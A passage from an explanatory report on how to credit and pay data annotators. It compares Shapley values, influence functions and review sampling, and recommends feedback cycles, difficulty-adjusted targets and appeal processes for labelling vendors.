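| C, A, B | 22 | 2 | 10 |
| C, B, A | 2 | 22 | 10 |
| Average | 11.33 | 11.33 | 11.33 |

For a team of n people, the formula is:

φ_i = (1/n) × Σ [v(S with i) − v(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

The sum covers every group S that doesn't include annotator i, |S| is the group's size, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of such groups of that size. At $10 a point, each annotator earns $113.33, and the payments add up to the full $340. A and B now share the credit for what they both cover, which neither received under the leave-one-out method.

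### Influence functions

Both methods require the engineers to train extra models. An influence function instead estimates the effect of removing a label from a model they have already trained:

influence_i = g_test · H⁻¹g_i

Each g is a gradient, a list of how much the error would change if each model parameter changed slightly. g_i is the gradient of the error on label i, and g_test is the gradient of the error on the test items. H, the Hessian, measures how sharply the total training error curves around the trained model. A positive result means that removing the label would raise the test error, so the label helps. Adding up the results for all of an annotator's labels estimates that person's effect on the test error.

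A simple model that predicts the average of the ratings 4, 4, 4 and 8 would predict 5, or 4 without the 8. If the error is half the squared difference, g for the 8 is 5 − 8 = −3 and H is 4. The estimated change from removing the 8, H⁻¹g, is −0.75, which gives a prediction of 4.25. This underestimates the change because removing a rating also changes H.

*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) corrects for this. In simple models, the correction divides each estimate by 1 − h_i, where h_i measures how much the model depends on that one item. In the example h is 1/4, so the corrected change is −1, which is exact. Adding up corrected estimates still gives an approximation. If one annotator supplied the 8 and one of the 4s, removing both would bring the average to 4, but the corrected estimates together predict 4.33.

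Rubinstein and Hopkins tested the correction on five image, text and sound tasks with 1,600 to 9,600 training items. They removed between 0.1% and 5% of the items, retrained the model and compared the actual change with the estimates. The corrected estimates were close in almost every case, while the uncorrected estimates were usually too small. One annotator's 400 dusk images are 2% of the batch, which is within the range they tested. However, they used only logistic regression, a much simpler model than a network that finds cyclists.

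### Computing costs

Calculating exact Shapley values requires training a model on the data from every possible combination of annotators. Ghorbani and Zou reduce the work by adding annotators' data in randomly sampled orders and stopping partway through an order once more data barely changes the model's performance.

| Method | Computing needed for 50 annotators |
|---|---|
| Leaving one out | 51 training runs |
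| Exact Shapley value | More than 10¹⁵ training runs |
| Shapley value from 100 random orders | Up to 5,000 training runs |
| Shapley value within one run | One run, at normal speed or about half speed |

The last row comes from Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*. A model learns in many small steps, each using a small batch of items. At each step, the software checks whether the adjustment that fits a training item also reduces the error on a set of validation items, then adds up the results:

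φ_i ≈ Σ η_t × (g_i · g_val)

Here η_t is the size of step t, and the sum covers the steps that used item i. This version adds almost no time to training, and it estimated the effect of a single step with an error below 10%. A more precise version had an error below 4% but roughly doubles training time. It also accounts for overlap, so near-identical items share their value.

Wang, Mittal and colleagues tried the method on GPT-2, a small language model, and the Pile, a public collection of text. About 16% of the texts received negative values. With those texts removed, training took about 25% fewer steps to reach the same test error. This is good evidence that the values can help to clean a dataset. But the researchers valued texts rather than annotators, and the buyer has to choose its validation items before training starts.

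### Tests on preference labels and expert decisions

In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied influence functions to a reward model built on Llama-3-8B, an open language model. They took 15,000 preference labels and switched about 6.6% of them to favour the longer answer. They then measured each label's influence using a validation set of good, concise answers. Influence would rank a switched label as more harmful than an unswitched one 80% of the time. For labels switched to favour flattering or overly agreeable answers, the figure was 71%.

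Reviewers also checked the original labels for mistakes, looking at the 100 with the most harmful influence scores and 100 chosen at random.

| Labels reviewed | Wrong | Correct | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 most harmful by influence | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 100 chosen at random | 13 | 69 | 18 |

For 100,000 labels, the method took 11.1 hours to prepare compressed gradients and then 92 seconds to calculate influence. It worked with as few as 50 validation items, but it was much worse at detecting length bias when those items came from a different dataset.

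A larger test suggests that influence scores can also introduce a bias. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) used 155,577 votes from Arena, a website where people compare chatbot answers. Keeping only the votes that influence functions rated highest skewed the selection towards longer answers. A reward model trained on such votes may learn to judge answers by their length.

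Driss and colleagues got better results by learning a weight for each vote. They trained a model, calculated how a small change in each weight would affect its error on trusted science, maths and coding judgments, adjusted the weights and repeated the process. The error score was 0.578, compared with 0.619 for the best method that selected votes by attribution. A model that gave every answer an even chance would score 0.693. Weights learned with a small model also improved a model 14 times larger. Because the method weighted individual votes, the result doesn't show how well it would rank the people who cast them.

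De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) ran the closest test on identifiable people in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*. They trained a model to predict which child maltreatment reports hotline workers would refer for investigation. They then added up the influence of each worker's past decisions on a prediction, to see whether it depended on many workers or only one or two. They used the results to find types of case on which workers seemed to agree, but did not use them to pay or advise workers.

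### Small effects and late results

If the 20,000 dusk labels raise the carmaker's accuracy by 2 percentage points, the average annotator accounts for 0.04 points, or four images in a test set of 10,000. Training the same model twice can easily produce a bigger difference. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) found pairs of runs whose test accuracy differed by more than 1%, even though only the random seed, which sets details such as the order of the training items, had changed.

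If results typically vary by 0.2 points from run to run, engineers would need about 400 training runs with the annotator's labels and 400 without them to reliably measure an effect of 0.04 points. Influence functions estimate the effect without retraining, but only for one trained model, and another random seed would have produced a different model.

Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, estimated the value of 20 photographs, 5 of them mislabelled, in five sets of training runs that differed only in their random seeds. The average correlation between the resulting rankings was about 0.001 for leave-one-out and 0.038 for the Shapley value, so a photograph's rank in one set barely predicted its rank in another. Adding up the values of 400 labels per annotator should reduce the noise, but Wang and Jia did not test that.

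Averaging over many runs would also help, but it would be expensive. Wang and Jia suggest using the Banzhaf value instead, which gives every possible group of colleagues equal weight. They prove that it tolerates more noise than any other rule in the same family. In the three-annotator example, it gives each person 11.5 points, for a total of 34.5 rather than 34, so a buyer would have to scale the payments down slightly.

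Annotators would also have to wait for the model to finish training, by which time the project may be over. *Rewarding High-Quality Data via Influence for Linear Regression* (Richardson, Filos-Ratsikas and Faltings, 2019) proposes paying after each batch. It proves that honest reporting is then a contributor's best choice if everyone else is honest, at least for a model that fits a straight line.

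The scheme pays far more for early data than for late data. If the model starts with Q placeholder items, the value of an item that arrives after x others is roughly proportional to 1/(Q + x)³. With 100 placeholders, an item that arrives after 100 others is worth an eighth as much as the first, and one that arrives after 900 is worth a thousandth. This encourages people to submit data quickly, but someone who joins a project in its second month would earn very little for equally careful work.

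### Colleagues, assignments and scoring rules

An annotator's value also depends on who else the vendor hires. If B had never joined the team in the example, A's Shapley value would be 21 instead of 11.33 for the same labels. *Collaborative Data Acquisition* (2019) points out that workers paid this way may earn more by not telling others about the job. Its solution is to calculate the first recruits' shares without counting the people they bring in.

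An annotator's measured effect on the model also depends on which images the vendor assigns them, since dusk images probably help the model more than daylight ones. The vendor could assign images at random or compare only annotators who labelled similar images, but either would make it harder to send difficult images to the people who label them best.

The buyer must also decide how to score models trained on very little data, which can greatly change what each annotator is paid. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, note that a widely available software package ignores groups of fewer than five items by default. Suppose the carmaker decides that one annotator's labels are too few to train a useful model, and so sets the gain from A, B or C alone to zero. The Shapley values become 9.67 for A and B and 14.67 for C. At $10 a point, C gains $33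 and the others lose about $17 each, even though the labels and the final model are the same.

Both versions are defensible, so an honest buyer has no clear reason to choose one. Diehl and Wilson show that a dishonest buyer could easily search such choices for one that favours particular people. The Banzhaf value reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (2025) scored how steady rankings stay when the performance measure changes, with higher scores for steadier rankings. Banzhaf scored 0.57 and Shapley 0.17 on a set of handwritten digits, but the two were close on some other datasets.

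### Correct labels with negative values

A label can be correct and still appear to harm the model. Ghorbani and Zou valued patient data from 22 British health centres by how much it helped to predict cancer. For colon cancer, the Nottingham centre's data received a clearly negative value. They suspect this was because its patients differed from those at other centres. Age was the strongest predictor of the disease across all the centres, but in Nottingham patients with and without a diagnosis did not differ significantly in age.

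An annotator who correctly labels rare images, such as people carrying bicycles over their shoulders, could lose pay in the same way if the test set contains no such images. A careful annotator could also appear to lower the model's performance if the test labels contain the same mistakes as the other annotators' labels.

Standard influence functions give some annotators negative values even when everyone works well. In a fully trained model, the gradients of all the training labels cancel out, as in the ratings example, where 1 + 1 + 1 − 3 = 0. The influence values therefore add up to zero, so some annotators can have positive values only if others have negative ones. Richardson and colleagues fix this with a more precise approximation.

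Another response is to judge labels partly by their source. Zahn, Beton and Chana (2026), in *ANML*, give each item a weight:

w = q × v × r × T

The factor q measures how closely the item's gradient matches those of other items, v shows whether someone has verified the data, r is the contributor's reputation, and T reflects how recent the item is. A good reputation could protect a contributor whose correct labels look unusual. Pooling evidence by contributor also helps to find bad data. In a simulation with ten contributors, weighting whole contributors improved results 1.3 times as much as weighting single items when the wrong labels were obvious, and 5.3 times as much when they were subtle.

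This depends on reliable reputations. When Zahn and colleagues replaced the verification and reputation scores with random noise, multiplying the factors produced 85% more errors than using gradients alone. The scores needed a correlation of about 0.5 with true quality to be useful. Zahn and colleagues therefore recommend averaging the two kinds of evidence, or ignoring reputation when it doesn't match the gradients. All of their scores were simulated, and their largest dataset had about 32,600 items.

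Weighting labels by reputation also puts newcomers at a disadvantage. Under the formula, an annotator with a reputation of 0.4 gets half the weight of one with 0.8 for identical labels. Zahn and colleagues say that their weight doesn't measure how much worse the model would perform without a contribution, so it can't by itself support pay based on a label's effect.

### Review, team feedback or individual pay

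The evidence is strongest for using attribution to decide which labels to recheck. In Min and colleagues' survey, flagged labels were wrong more than three times as often as random ones. A reviewer can keep the correct ones, so a false alarm wastes only a few minutes. If the buyer instead cut pay for every flagged label, 38 of the 100 deductions would be for correct labels and another 15 for ties.

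Feedback to teams is less well tested but promising, because a team's effect is easier to measure than one person's. If the carmaker's 50 annotators work in ten teams of five, the average team accounts for 0.2 points of accuracy, and the engineers would need about 16 runs with its labels and 16 without, instead of 400 of each for one annotator. *WeShap* (2024) similarly uses Shapley values to score whole sources of labels, although its sources are automatic rules rather than people.

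Min and colleagues simulated what such feedback might achieve. A simulated non-expert, "Bob", compared 8,218 pairs of answers but misjudged the importance of qualities such as correctness and length. The researchers used influence functions to assess his labels against 432 pairs judged by a simulated expert, "Alice", and software then adjusted his priorities. His agreement with Alice rose by 15.8%, but the reward model's accuracy rose by only 2.2%. The simulation assumed that Bob followed the advice perfectly and differed from Alice only in his priorities. A real team might still benefit from hearing that its labels favour long answers, especially if it had examples to discuss.

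Paying individual annotators by their effect on a model has the weakest support. None of these studies tried it with real annotators, and an annotator's earnings could change with the random seed, a colleague's arrival or the buyer's scoring rule. Contracts based on checked samples, like those in *How Humans Help LLMs*, avoid these problems because they don't depend on the trained model. A buyer can still use attribution to find labels worth checking, but it should base pay on a separate sample not chosen by influence. Otherwise, people whose correct labels look unusual would face more checks, and more of their ordinary mistakes would be found.

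## What an operation would have to put in place

A buyer can give annotators useful feedback without calculating each person's effect on the model. If the carmaker's model keeps missing people pushing bicycles at dusk, an engineer can check how annotators labelled similar training images. Some labels may be wrong, but the guidelines could also be vague, or the training data may contain few such images.

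Many operations seem to lack this kind of feedback. For *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025), Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues interviewed 20 experts on automated driving from six companies and four research institutes in Europe. They identified 18 recurring problems. Among those that leave data incomplete, a missing feedback loop was one of the two that came up most often. A quality expert at an annotation company said that teams repeat mistakes because they can't adjust their approach during the work. The interviews don't show how many errors better feedback would prevent.

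### The feedback cycle

For each label, the vendor first needs to record who made it, which version of the guidelines the annotator had, what pre-label they saw and any doubt they noted. If a reviewer changes the label, the record should also give the reason. Without the version number, nobody can tell whether an annotator broke a rule or labelled the image before the rule existed.

Miceli, Schuessler and Yang did several weeks of fieldwork at annotation companies in Buenos Aires and Sofia for *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020). They found that the reasons behind labelling decisions mostly went unrecorded, and recommended that buyers keep their instructions and a record of how they settled ambiguities.

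The record should also allow more than one name per label. *Making Data Work Count* (Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) draws on 160 hours of observation at two annotation centres in India. In one case, a group of annotators checked a single bill from a shop without tills, each following a different child through the video. The centre credited each decision to only one person, so annotators got no recognition for helping a colleague.

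Next, the buyer collects the model's errors from tests and from real use. Someone first rechecks the test label, because the model may have been right. The engineer then examines the most similar training images, perhaps finding them with an attribution method, and sorts the error by cause.

| Cause | What the engineer finds | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | Labels on similar images break a clear rule | The vendor and its annotators |
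| Unclear instruction | Annotators read the rule differently, or there is no rule | Whoever writes the guidelines |
| Missing examples | The training data has few similar images | The buyer, who orders more |
| Fault of the model | Many similar images have correct labels | The buyer's engineers |

Suppose the carmaker examines 100 apparent errors and finds that 10 come from wrong test labels, 20 from wrong training labels, 25 from unclear instructions, 35 from missing examples and 10 from the model. Only the 45 caused by wrong training labels or unclear instructions call for feedback to annotators or a change in the guidelines. If the carmaker returned all 100 to annotators as labelling mistakes, it would blame them for many errors they could not have prevented.

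An annotator's mistake and an unclear instruction can produce the same wrong label. A good test is whether another careful annotator with the same guidelines would have made the same choice. One of Saeeda and colleagues' interviewees described a category list from the United States that didn't include trams, so even a careful annotator using it could not have labelled a tram correctly.

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a similar method in *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* to build a test of AI agents on office work. Experts and checking software scored the same files, and the team sorted the disagreements by cause. They corrected the software if it had a bug, rewrote the scoring criterion if it was ambiguous, and agreed on a common standard if the experts had interpreted the criterion differently. If the task had several valid solutions, they changed the software to accept them all.

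The vendor then shows each annotator their wrong labels, with the correct answer and the rule, and pays for the time they spend reading this feedback and correcting the labels. Unclear instructions go to the person who can rewrite them. Replacing a confusing rule is usually better than adding another page. A perception expert at an annotation company told Saeeda and colleagues that annotators should not have to read 140 pages to understand the guidelines. Everyone also needs the same current version, because instructions can change or lose details as they pass from the carmaker through its suppliers.

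Finally, the vendor checks whether the next batch has fewer errors of the kind it tried to fix. If the error rate on people pushing bicycles falls from 40% to 20%, about 80 such images from before the change and 80 from after it would usually be enough to detect the improvement. Detecting a fall in the overall error rate from 5% to 4% would require about 6,700 images from each batch. The vendor could also give half of the annotators the new rule a week early, to separate the rule's effect from improvement through practice. The buyer still has to test whether the corrected labels improve the model.

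### Choosing which labels to review

Reviewers can recheck only a fraction of the labels. They can estimate a batch's accuracy by rechecking a random sample, but they will find more mistakes to correct if they recheck suspicious labels.

In *Generalizable Error Modeling for Search Relevance Data Annotation Tasks*, Peters, Hashemi and Rae (2023) of Apple tested a way to find suspicious labels in a large search-rating programme. Annotators had rated search results for music, video and mobile apps on a five-step scale from "Perfect" to "Unacceptable". A Taylor Swift song, for example, is an unacceptable result for "Master of Puppets", a Metallica song. The researchers had 42,611 ratings from 751 annotators. Experts had already checked these ratings and found about 10% of them wrong.

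One model was trained to predict which ratings were wrong, but not what the correct ratings were. It used facts about the task, such as how common the search was, about the annotator, such as their experience and recent error rate, and about the annotator's behaviour, such as the time they spent on the task and the length of any comment.

Peters and colleagues measured the model's accuracy by AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong rating as more suspect than a randomly chosen correct one. The model scored 0.75 for music and 0.65 for both video and apps, where guessing would score 0.5. A single model trained on all three did about as well, so a company might not need a new one for every project.

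Even with this moderate accuracy, reviewers could find 80% of the errors in the music ratings by checking about 3,000 ratings, starting with the most suspicious, instead of about 5,000 at random. Among the first 100, they would find errors at more than four times the random rate. The 40% reduction in checking applies only to music, and it comes from reordering past checks, not from a trial in a working operation. If 10% of the ratings were wrong, about 2,500 of the 3,000 ratings checked would still be correct.

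Peters and colleagues warn that reviewers may judge a rating more harshly if they know the software flagged it. They suggest hiding the predictions and showing the selected ratings in random order. They also warn that the model may become less accurate as the work changes, and that a sample of flagged ratings overstates the overall error rate.

As with attribution, the vendor should score annotators only on the random sample. Past performance was among the strongest predictors, so if mistakes found in the suspicious sample counted towards an annotator's error rate, one bad week could lead the software to flag more and more of their work.

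The model also predicts only whether a label breaks the guidelines. A buyer should therefore have reviewers check some labels on items that resemble the model's known failures, even if the software hasn't flagged them.

### Targets and bonuses that allow for difficulty

A fair target counts standard minutes instead of items:

n₁s₁ + n₂s₂ + … = minutes available for labelling

Here n is the number of items of each kind, and s is the time one item of that kind normally takes with full care. If an easy image takes 4 minutes and a hard one takes 15, as before, an eight-hour day could be 120 easy images, 32 hard ones, or 45 easy and 20 hard, so an annotator would have no reason to avoid the hard images.

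The standard times have to come from careful work on a representative sample. The Indian centres had a separate average time for each type of task, which is better than one target for everything, but they measured it over only an hour or so. A senior manager said annotators can't keep up that pace when they repeat the same task for long periods. Buyers also pushed the hourly targets up. On one mapping project, the centre estimated 50 tasks an hour from its trial, but the buyer wanted 60 to 70.

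One standard time can still be unfair if items of the same type vary widely. *How to Diagnose and Improve Annotation Performance* (Buhl, 2026) describes a demonstration by the software company Encord in which one annotator took about four times as long per task as the others. Reviewers rejected this annotator's labels for cars about as often as everyone else's. The tasks took longer because the images contained more vehicles, so each one needed more outlines. This is a sales demonstration, but a manager with only an item count could easily mistake such an annotator for a slow worker.

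The vendor could group images by object count, lighting and blur, and let annotators report any that take unusually long. A reviewer would check some of these reports, since annotators would gain from exaggerating.

A bonus for speed should depend on passing a quality check. Zhou and colleagues used this rule with 20 annotators they hired to measure how long people need for office tasks such as reformatting a document. Two people did each task, and an expert checked the results.

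| Result | Points |
|---|---|
| Both pass first time, in similar times | 1.5 each |
| Both pass first time, but one takes over 1.3 times as long | 2 for the faster, 1 for the slower |
| One has to revise the work | 0 for that person, 1.5 for the other |
| Both have to revise the work | 0 each |

If the times differed by more than that ratio, a third person did the task under similar rules. Zhou and colleagues combined each person's points daily. Among those whose work met the standard, the top quarter earned 1.5 times the base salary for the day, and the next quarter earned 1.25 times.

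An annotator who rushed and failed the check gained nothing, but the rule has gaps. Points don't depend on task length. If the daily score is a total, someone who finishes four two-hour tasks can earn 8 points, while someone with one eight-hour task can earn at most 2. Zhou and colleagues assigned tasks at random, but if a vendor let people choose, they would pick the short ones. Because the bonuses depend on rank, annotators could also agree to slow down together and collect the same money for less work.

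They could also neglect details that the expert is unlikely to notice. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the experts couldn't verify everything. When software later scored the work in detail, the best human submission for each task averaged 27.79 out of 100 and scored zero on 29% of tasks. Work could therefore pass the expert's check and still have serious faults. The scores don't show that anyone cheated, because a single failed usability check was enough for a zero.

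A labelling company could fix the first gap by awarding points for standard minutes. If it paid the bonus for reaching a fixed threshold instead of by ranking, workers would gain nothing by slowing down together. Thoroughly checking a few randomly chosen items would make neglecting details riskier.

### A weekly budget for 20 annotators

Suppose 20 annotators each work 40 hours a week and label 12 images an hour, and about 10% of their labels are wrong. They produce 9,600 labels a week. At $24 an hour, fee included, the work costs $19,200, or $2 a label.

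The vendor now has reviewers check 600 labels a week. They check 200 chosen at random and find 20 errors, then check 400 suspicious ones and find 100 more. The annotators correct all 120 errors and each spend 90 minutes on feedback. Reviewers cost $32 an hour and the buyer's engineer costs $80.

| Activity | Hours a week | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Checking 600 labels, 3 minutes each | 30 | $960 |
| Sorting the model's errors by cause | 6 | $480 |
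| Feedback for 20 annotators | 30 | $720 (360 labels forgone) |
| Correcting 120 labels, 5 minutes each | 10 | $240 (120 labels forgone) |
| Total | 76 | $2,400 |

The annotators now produce 9,120 new labels, 5% fewer than before. At the old error rate, 912 of these would be wrong. Whether the programme pays for itself depends on how much the buyer gains from removing one wrong label. The last column assumes that reviewers always find the same share of the wrong labels.

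| Value of removing one wrong label | Wrong labels to remove each week | Error rate annotators must reach before corrections |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 120 | 10% (no improvement needed) |
| $10 | 240 | 8.5% |
| $5 | 480 | 5.5% |
| $2 | 1,200 | Impossible |

If each error costs $20, the corrections alone cover the cost. If each costs $10, the feedback also has to cut the annotators' own error rate by 1.5 percentage points. That seems achievable if the current guidelines are vague, since clear rules raised accuracy by almost 11 points in Laux and colleagues' experiment. But a team that started with 98% accuracy would make only about 180 errors a week, so it could not remove 240.

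The buyer could estimate the value of removing an error from the cost of removing it another way. If reviewers checked labels at random, they would look at ten labels, at $1.60 each, to find each wrong one, and relabelling it would cost $2, for a total of $18. Removing an error may be worth much less than that if it is one of many scattered mistakes, or much more if it belongs to a cluster that makes cars fail to detect cyclists.

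The contract determines who pays for checking and feedback. If the buyer pays by the label, the vendor loses $960 in sales and spends another $960 on reviewers, while the buyer gets the better data. At one of the Indian centres, managers checked every submitted task at their own expense, hoping the client would later pay for more staff. One manager said the client was "not that focussed on quality" at the time. A quality analyst in Buenos Aires said a client wouldn't accept the cost of cross-checking. A contract could avoid this by having the buyer pay for checking and feedback separately from labels.

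### Secret models and short projects

Buyers often tell annotators very little about what the labels are for. In Sofia, annotators outlined damage in photographs of cars for a Spanish client. The founder of the annotation company believed the client was building an app for insurers, but the annotator who managed the project didn't know the purpose. The client regarded even the details of its labels as a strategic advantage and asked Miceli and colleagues not to publish them.

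This secrecy can lower label quality. A machine-learning expert told Saeeda and colleagues that annotators often say they could do better if they knew what the data would train. For example, someone who knows that the boxes they draw will help a car avoid collisions has a reason not to draw them too small.

Buyers have good reasons to keep a model's failures secret, because a vendor may also work for their competitors and a list of failures shows where the model is weak. But a buyer can send useful feedback without giving the vendor access to its model or overall test scores. For each label the buyer sends back, the vendor needs the label's ID, the correct answer, the relevant rule and a short explanation. A carmaker, for example, can add a general note that its model has trouble with people pushing bicycles.

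Examples shown to annotators should come from the training images, and the test images should stay private. If annotators studied the test images and the carmaker then added those images to the training data, the model could score well on the test without improving elsewhere.

Short projects leave little time for any of this. At 12 images an hour, 20 annotators would finish the carmaker's 20,000 images in about ten and a half working days. If the engineers took three weeks to train and test the model, their findings would arrive after the annotators had moved to other work. Buhl recommends working in small batches, training early models on partial data and sharing the results with annotators. The carmaker could have 2,000 images labelled first, which would take about a day, and wait for the results before ordering the rest. Annotators would need other paid work in the meantime, or the vendor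 might lose the people it had just trained.

When a project must finish quickly, the buyer can still use the findings to improve the guidelines for the next one. That won't help the annotators who have already left, but their replacements won't have to discover the same problems.

### Appeals and legitimate disagreement

Annotators need a safe way to object, because they sometimes know that an instruction or a correction is wrong. At the companies Miceli and colleagues visited, difficult questions went up through reviewers and managers to the client, who had the final say. A reviewer in Buenos Aires concluded "I had been wrong all along" after the client rejected an interpretation the reviewer had been certain of.

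The Indian centres recorded an error against the annotator whenever a checker changed a label. In one case, an annotator matching products couldn't tell whether an item was a film or a video game, and neither could several colleagues. One of them advised skipping the item, because a drop in accuracy would lead to a meeting and a lecture. The buyer was therefore not warned that the product information or the instructions were unclear. An "unclear" button that doesn't lower the annotator's score would have let the annotator report the problem.

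An appeal could work much like a second review. The annotator gives a short reason, and a reviewer who was not involved in the first decision compares the two answers without knowing who gave which. If the appeal succeeds, the vendor restores the annotator's score and any lost pay. If annotators appealed a tenth of the 120 corrections in the weekly budget and each appeal took ten minutes, reviewers would spend only two hours a week on appeals.

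Appeals are especially important for gold questions, because one wrong answer in the key can cost many people a bonus. Suppose 14 of 20 annotators, each right 95% of the time, give the same answer and the key marks it wrong. Independent mistakes would almost never produce that result, so the vendor should suspend the question and have someone examine it. The 14 may still share a misunderstanding, so the vendor shouldn't automatically accept the majority's answer. If the key was wrong, the vendor should rescore everyone who answered, including those who didn't appeal.

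An appeal should separate disputes about the labelling rule from disputes about the facts. The buyer is entitled to set the rule, such as whether a person pushing a bicycle counts as a cyclist, but it can't decide that a photograph of a pram shows a bicycle.

Annotators can disagree about a preference label without any of them being wrong. Suppose six of ten careful annotators prefer a short answer about treating a burn and four prefer a more detailed one. If the vendor marked the four as wrong, it would teach everyone to guess what the majority will choose. The vendor should keep all ten judgments and correct annotators only on questions that have a right answer, such as whether a response contains a medical error. A one-sentence reason for each choice would help reviewers tell a difference in taste from a careless reading.

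Even complete agreement doesn't prove that a label is sound. For a facial recognition project, annotators in Sofia sorted people in photographs by sex, age and seven ethnic categories. They found the choices obvious, and nobody raised a question with the project manager. An operation that looked only for disagreement would have had no reason to examine those categories.

### Whether incentives displace motivation

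Some researchers object to relying on bonuses at all. *When Incentives Backfire, Data Stops Being Human* (Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025, originally titled *Economics of Sourcing Human Data*) argues that heavy use of external rewards can weaken intrinsic motivation, the wish to do a task for its own sake. Workers then do whatever earns the reward with the least effort. The company responds with more rewards and tighter control, which weakens their motivation further.

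The main experiment cited is a 1973 study of preschool children who already enjoyed drawing. One group was promised a reward and received it, another received an unexpected reward, and a third received none. Afterwards, the children who had expected a reward spent less of their free time drawing than the others. The drawings they had made for the reward were also rated slightly lower in quality.

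One explanation is that the children came to see drawing as something they did for the reward. Another is that a promised reward makes an activity feel less like a free choice. Santy and colleagues also point to Wikipedia and open-source software, where people produce valuable work without pay.

This is weak evidence about annotators. The children already drew for pleasure, whereas most annotators took the job for money and few people would do it unpaid. The strongest result is about what the children did after the rewards stopped, but annotators are normally paid for as long as they work. Wikipedia's volunteers also differ from annotators because they choose their own subjects and can leave whenever they get bored.

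Santy and colleagues suggest games as an alternative. Players of the ESP Game, launched in 2004, produced millions of image labels while trying to agree on descriptions of pictures. But the researchers know of no game that has kept supplying data for machine learning over the long term, and a buyer with a deadline can't rely on people finding its images entertaining.

The argument is more convincing as a warning about control. Some annotators care about the quality of their work. The workers who stopped because they feared giving Mao and colleagues bad data seem to have been among them. A system that records every changed label as a personal failure could discourage such annotators, even if it never affects their pay. Santy and colleagues accept small incentives and recognition after the work is finished, which fits the finding that an unexpected reward did not reduce the children's interest.

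Feedback doesn't have to affect pay. A vendor can pay a secure hourly wage, explain what the labels are for and show annotators their mistakes privately, without counting them in a performance score. Dow and colleagues' reviewers, who earned a fixed $1.50, wrote better reviews with feedback than without it, although more people dropped out of the feedback groups. This approach would also let annotators admit doubts without losing money. It would have less effect on people who don't care about the work, so the vendor would still need random checks and a way to deal with repeated carelessness.

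A vendor could test the objection by giving two randomly chosen groups the same feedback and adding a bonus for only one. After a few months it would stop the bonus and compare the two groups' work on hard items. If Santy and colleagues are right, the group that lost the bonus should do worse than the group that never had one.
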